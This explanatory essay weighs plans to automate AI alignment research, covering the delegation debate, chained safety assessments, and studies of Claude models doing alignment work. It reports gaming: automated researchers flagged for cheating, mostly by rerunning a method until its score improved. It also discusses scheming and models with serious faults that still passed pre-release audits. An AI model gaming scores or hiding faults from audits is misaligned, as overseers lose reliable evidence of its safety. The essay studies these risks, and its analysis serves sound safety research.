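Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that delegation usually goes badly when the client couldn't have done the work. A reader, Jonathan Paulson, objected that people successfully delegate such work all the time. The head of Boeing couldn't design a modern airliner alone, yet the company builds them. Paulson thinks this works because people can often be confident that a job has been done correctly without being able to do it themselves.

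Wentworth answered that most successful delegation has another explanation. Often the client could have done the work, or is buying a fairly standard product whose faults other experts would notice. Patients, for instance, are easily fooled by placebos, but doctors have some idea of which treatments shouldn't work. Wentworth's uncle, who runs a septic business, hired someone to write an app for tracking customers, and it was slow and buggy. Another reader pointed out that the uncle didn't need to know how to program to notice that. Wentworth agreed, but said his uncle would have needed to know how to program to choose a competent programmer.

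A third reader suggested that non-experts can delegate a task if they can easily see whether the result is a success. President Kennedy could have offered a prize for landing astronauts on the Moon even though he didn't know how to design a rocket. But Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox, couldn't have bought a vaccine this way, because nobody then had a standard method of testing whether a medicine worked. A prize would have attracted many remedies, and he would have had no good way to choose between them.

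Alignment research seems to include problems of both kinds. People can often confirm that a safety proposal has a specific flaw, but they can't confirm that it has none.

Some of Wentworth's critics add that if people can't recognise a good solution when an AI system offers one, human researchers will fail too. Wentworth replies that people can improve their understanding by doing more alignment research themselves, which will let them check more of an AI system's work. Many who favour automation agree that people should do this research now, partly to prepare for automating it, so much of the disagreement is about how much people have to understand before they delegate it to AI systems.

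### When a mistake may be final

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more fundamental objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review of the book, they think people could solve alignment by trial and error, as aviation pioneers solved the problems of flight, if they could keep trying. But a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to try again.

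The book's chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (*Resources for Chapter 11*) covers how AI companies approach the problem, including the idea of directing AI to solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to solve the problem would itself be too dangerous to rely on, and they call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

The natural reply is that developers can make their mistakes on weaker systems. Carlsmith's automated researcher needs only the ability of a top expert, and he finds it plausible that early systems of this kind won't be scheming. He thinks it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and he isn't convinced that a system needs long-term goals of its own to do research. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that experiments on weaker systems are informative and still object that people would eventually have to rely on a system that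 could overpower them, and that no earlier experiment would have tested exactly that situation.

Bowkis and colleagues show how the plan could fail even if no system was scheming. They imagine a series of AI systems, each of which helps people assess whether the next is safe. If the plan produces no solution, the developer at least knows that it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing assessment that is wrong. In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here the developer might have released a misaligned system by then.

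The risk grows with the number of assessments. If each of ten successive assessments had an independent 5% chance of approving a misaligned system, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. The true figure could be lower if later assessments caught earlier mistakes, or higher if a misaligned system distorted the assessment of its successor.

To make such errors easier to find, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI system periodically condense a large body of research into a few new results for people to check. A second system would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, which would show how much the condensed version had left out. They also suggest having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team try to catch them with AI help. This would give developers a rough estimate of b for realistic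 safety research.

### Ten alignment failures with measurable scores

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports on AI systems that did alignment research with little human guidance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, chose ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. For up to 48 hours, each copy repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw the resulting score on three to five public tests.

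Chen and colleagues scored each test by the share of a gap that the training closed, as Burns and colleagues did in their experiments with weak teachers. Here the gap was between the model's original result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on just one test scored zero overall.

According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, their leading methods also improved results on a test they had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. There were also improvements in almost every case when the models were tested with Petri, a tool in which another AI model improvises conversations to provoke bad behaviour. These results are good evidence that the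 methods changed how the models behaved, rather than only raising scores on the tests used in the search.

The comparison with people is less clear. On deception, the best automated method in each of several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six human researchers averaged 20%. But Anthropic says that Claude's best method beat the best human one by only 20%. The human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The automated researchers could choose the best of about 150 scored attempts, which inflates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of three points, the top one would look about eight points better than it was.

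The quality of the tests mattered here too. When the automated researchers worked towards a single test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check used so few questions that it could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell after the fixes for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Anthropic's statement that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities is therefore too strong.

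A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the automated researcher had rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, which amounts to retrying one proposal until it passes.

Few of the methods were unforeseen. For sycophancy, 98% of them used the same published technique, training the model on its own answers that didn't flatter the user. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method did much better than the usual ones in Petri's conversations about power-seeking, but worse in those about sycophancy. The systems succeeded mostly by quickly refining known ideas against a good set of tests, so the main result supports automated research more than it supports waiting for unforeseen solutions.

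In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it got the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is closer to the case that matters, where a weaker system helps align a stronger one. But the search directly optimized the Petri score, so the 65% isn't an independent test of the result.

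### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI systems a more open-ended task. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for its own reasoning, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

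The system reviewed the literature, repaired faulty software and ran hundreds of experiments, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The system had dropped its most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. It used less than half of its credit for reasoning on either paper. For one paper, it planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. For the other, it tried a few ways to detect a problem and concluded that no such method would work. One grader compared this reasoning to proving a general claim by example.

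The system also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human graders, but it mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of changing its approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviewers could help train better AI researchers, but they can't say how accurate the reviewers are. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The two papers therefore provide some evidence about b in the search example, but none about a.

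Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. But the verdicts weren't close, and when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it had nearly all the same problems.

They chose this method partly because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer could therefore submit many AI-written papers and announce only the accepted ones. An accepted paper would show very little unless the developer also said how many the reviewers had rejected.

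Chen and colleagues' automated researchers ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and succeeded when every attempt received a score within hours. In the other study, the model had to decide for itself whether an idea was worth pursuing, and it failed. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the studies also differed in other ways, including how they organised the AI systems and what counted as success. But the results fit Carlsmith's expectation that research with clear feedback will be easier to automate.

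### What developers say they will do

Anthropic is openly working towards automated alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether language models could help align themselves, given that they already help develop their successors. In its summary of Chen and colleagues' work, the company says it might want Claude to align stronger models directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people.

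Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on the company's research blog, offers a different kind of plan for early systems with general human-level abilities. Under this plan, even if developers don't solve alignment, they could still catch and correct a misaligned model with safeguards like the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also has several layers, combining AI help for the people who judge a model's behaviour with monitoring and access controls that would limit the harm if training failed.

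These plans rely less on an unforeseen solution, but they depend on noticing when something is wrong. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, and it found that biased reasoning, one cause for concern, was less common in its newer models. The company could correct its tests because the incidents were survivable, but they are still evidence that a model with a serious fault can pass a leading developer's audits.

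### Which plans meet the four conditions

| Position | Test | Safe search | Time | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed, because a solution will turn up | None named | None named | Assumed | None |
| Leike | People judge the research with AI help | A system no more capable than it needs to be | Short, if AI development also speeds up | Not specified |
| Carlsmith | Experiments first, then better tests for the rest | Prevent or detect scheming | Slow down AI development | A long pause, or enhanced human researchers |
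| Wentworth | Limited by what people understand | Not his main concern | People do more research first | Continued human research |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | None they would trust for superintelligence | None they would trust | Halt development first | The halt continues |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Not yet good enough for overall safety assessments | Assumes that the first system isn't scheming | Fix the tests before relying on them | Not their subject |

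The claim that a solution will turn up doesn't by itself meet any of the conditions. It might still come true, since a developer that adopted the first convincing proposal could be lucky. But the claim is only about how likely good proposals are, and in the search example the adopted proposal still had a one-in-three chance of being bad even when reviewers caught 95% of the bad ones.

Leike's plan is much better, because it requires a system that people can supervise and gives them help judging its work. The plan's success depends on how often people with AI help would accept a bad alignment proposal, which nobody has measured well. In Baig and colleagues' study, alignment researchers working without AI help barely agreed on which research proposals were better.

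Carlsmith's plan comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Chen and colleagues' results support its first stage, at least for faults that people already know how to measure. The later stages are still untested, and they need time that developers may not allow. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder faults may appear only after a system has worked on a task for days. An automated researcher that can run hundreds of half-hour experiments could run far fewer that take days.

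Wentworth and Bowkis et al. each give reasons to improve the test before relying on it, but neither implies that automated research is useless. Yudkowsky and Soares go further because they doubt that any test on weaker systems would be enough. Better reviewers wouldn't make the plan work if they are right. If they are wrong, halting development would delay the benefits of more capable systems, including medical research, but it would also give people time to discover that such tests can be enough.

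The fallback may be the hardest condition to meet. Carlsmith's alternatives include a sustained global pause and using AI to develop emulations of human brains, which could do the research quickly. He thinks it would be unwise to count on either. Before the search begins, a single developer can at least decide how low the measured rate of false acceptance must be, how many rejections would end the search, and what it would do then. If it plans to release the next model on schedule whatever the reviewers find, their rejections can't prevent a bad outcome.
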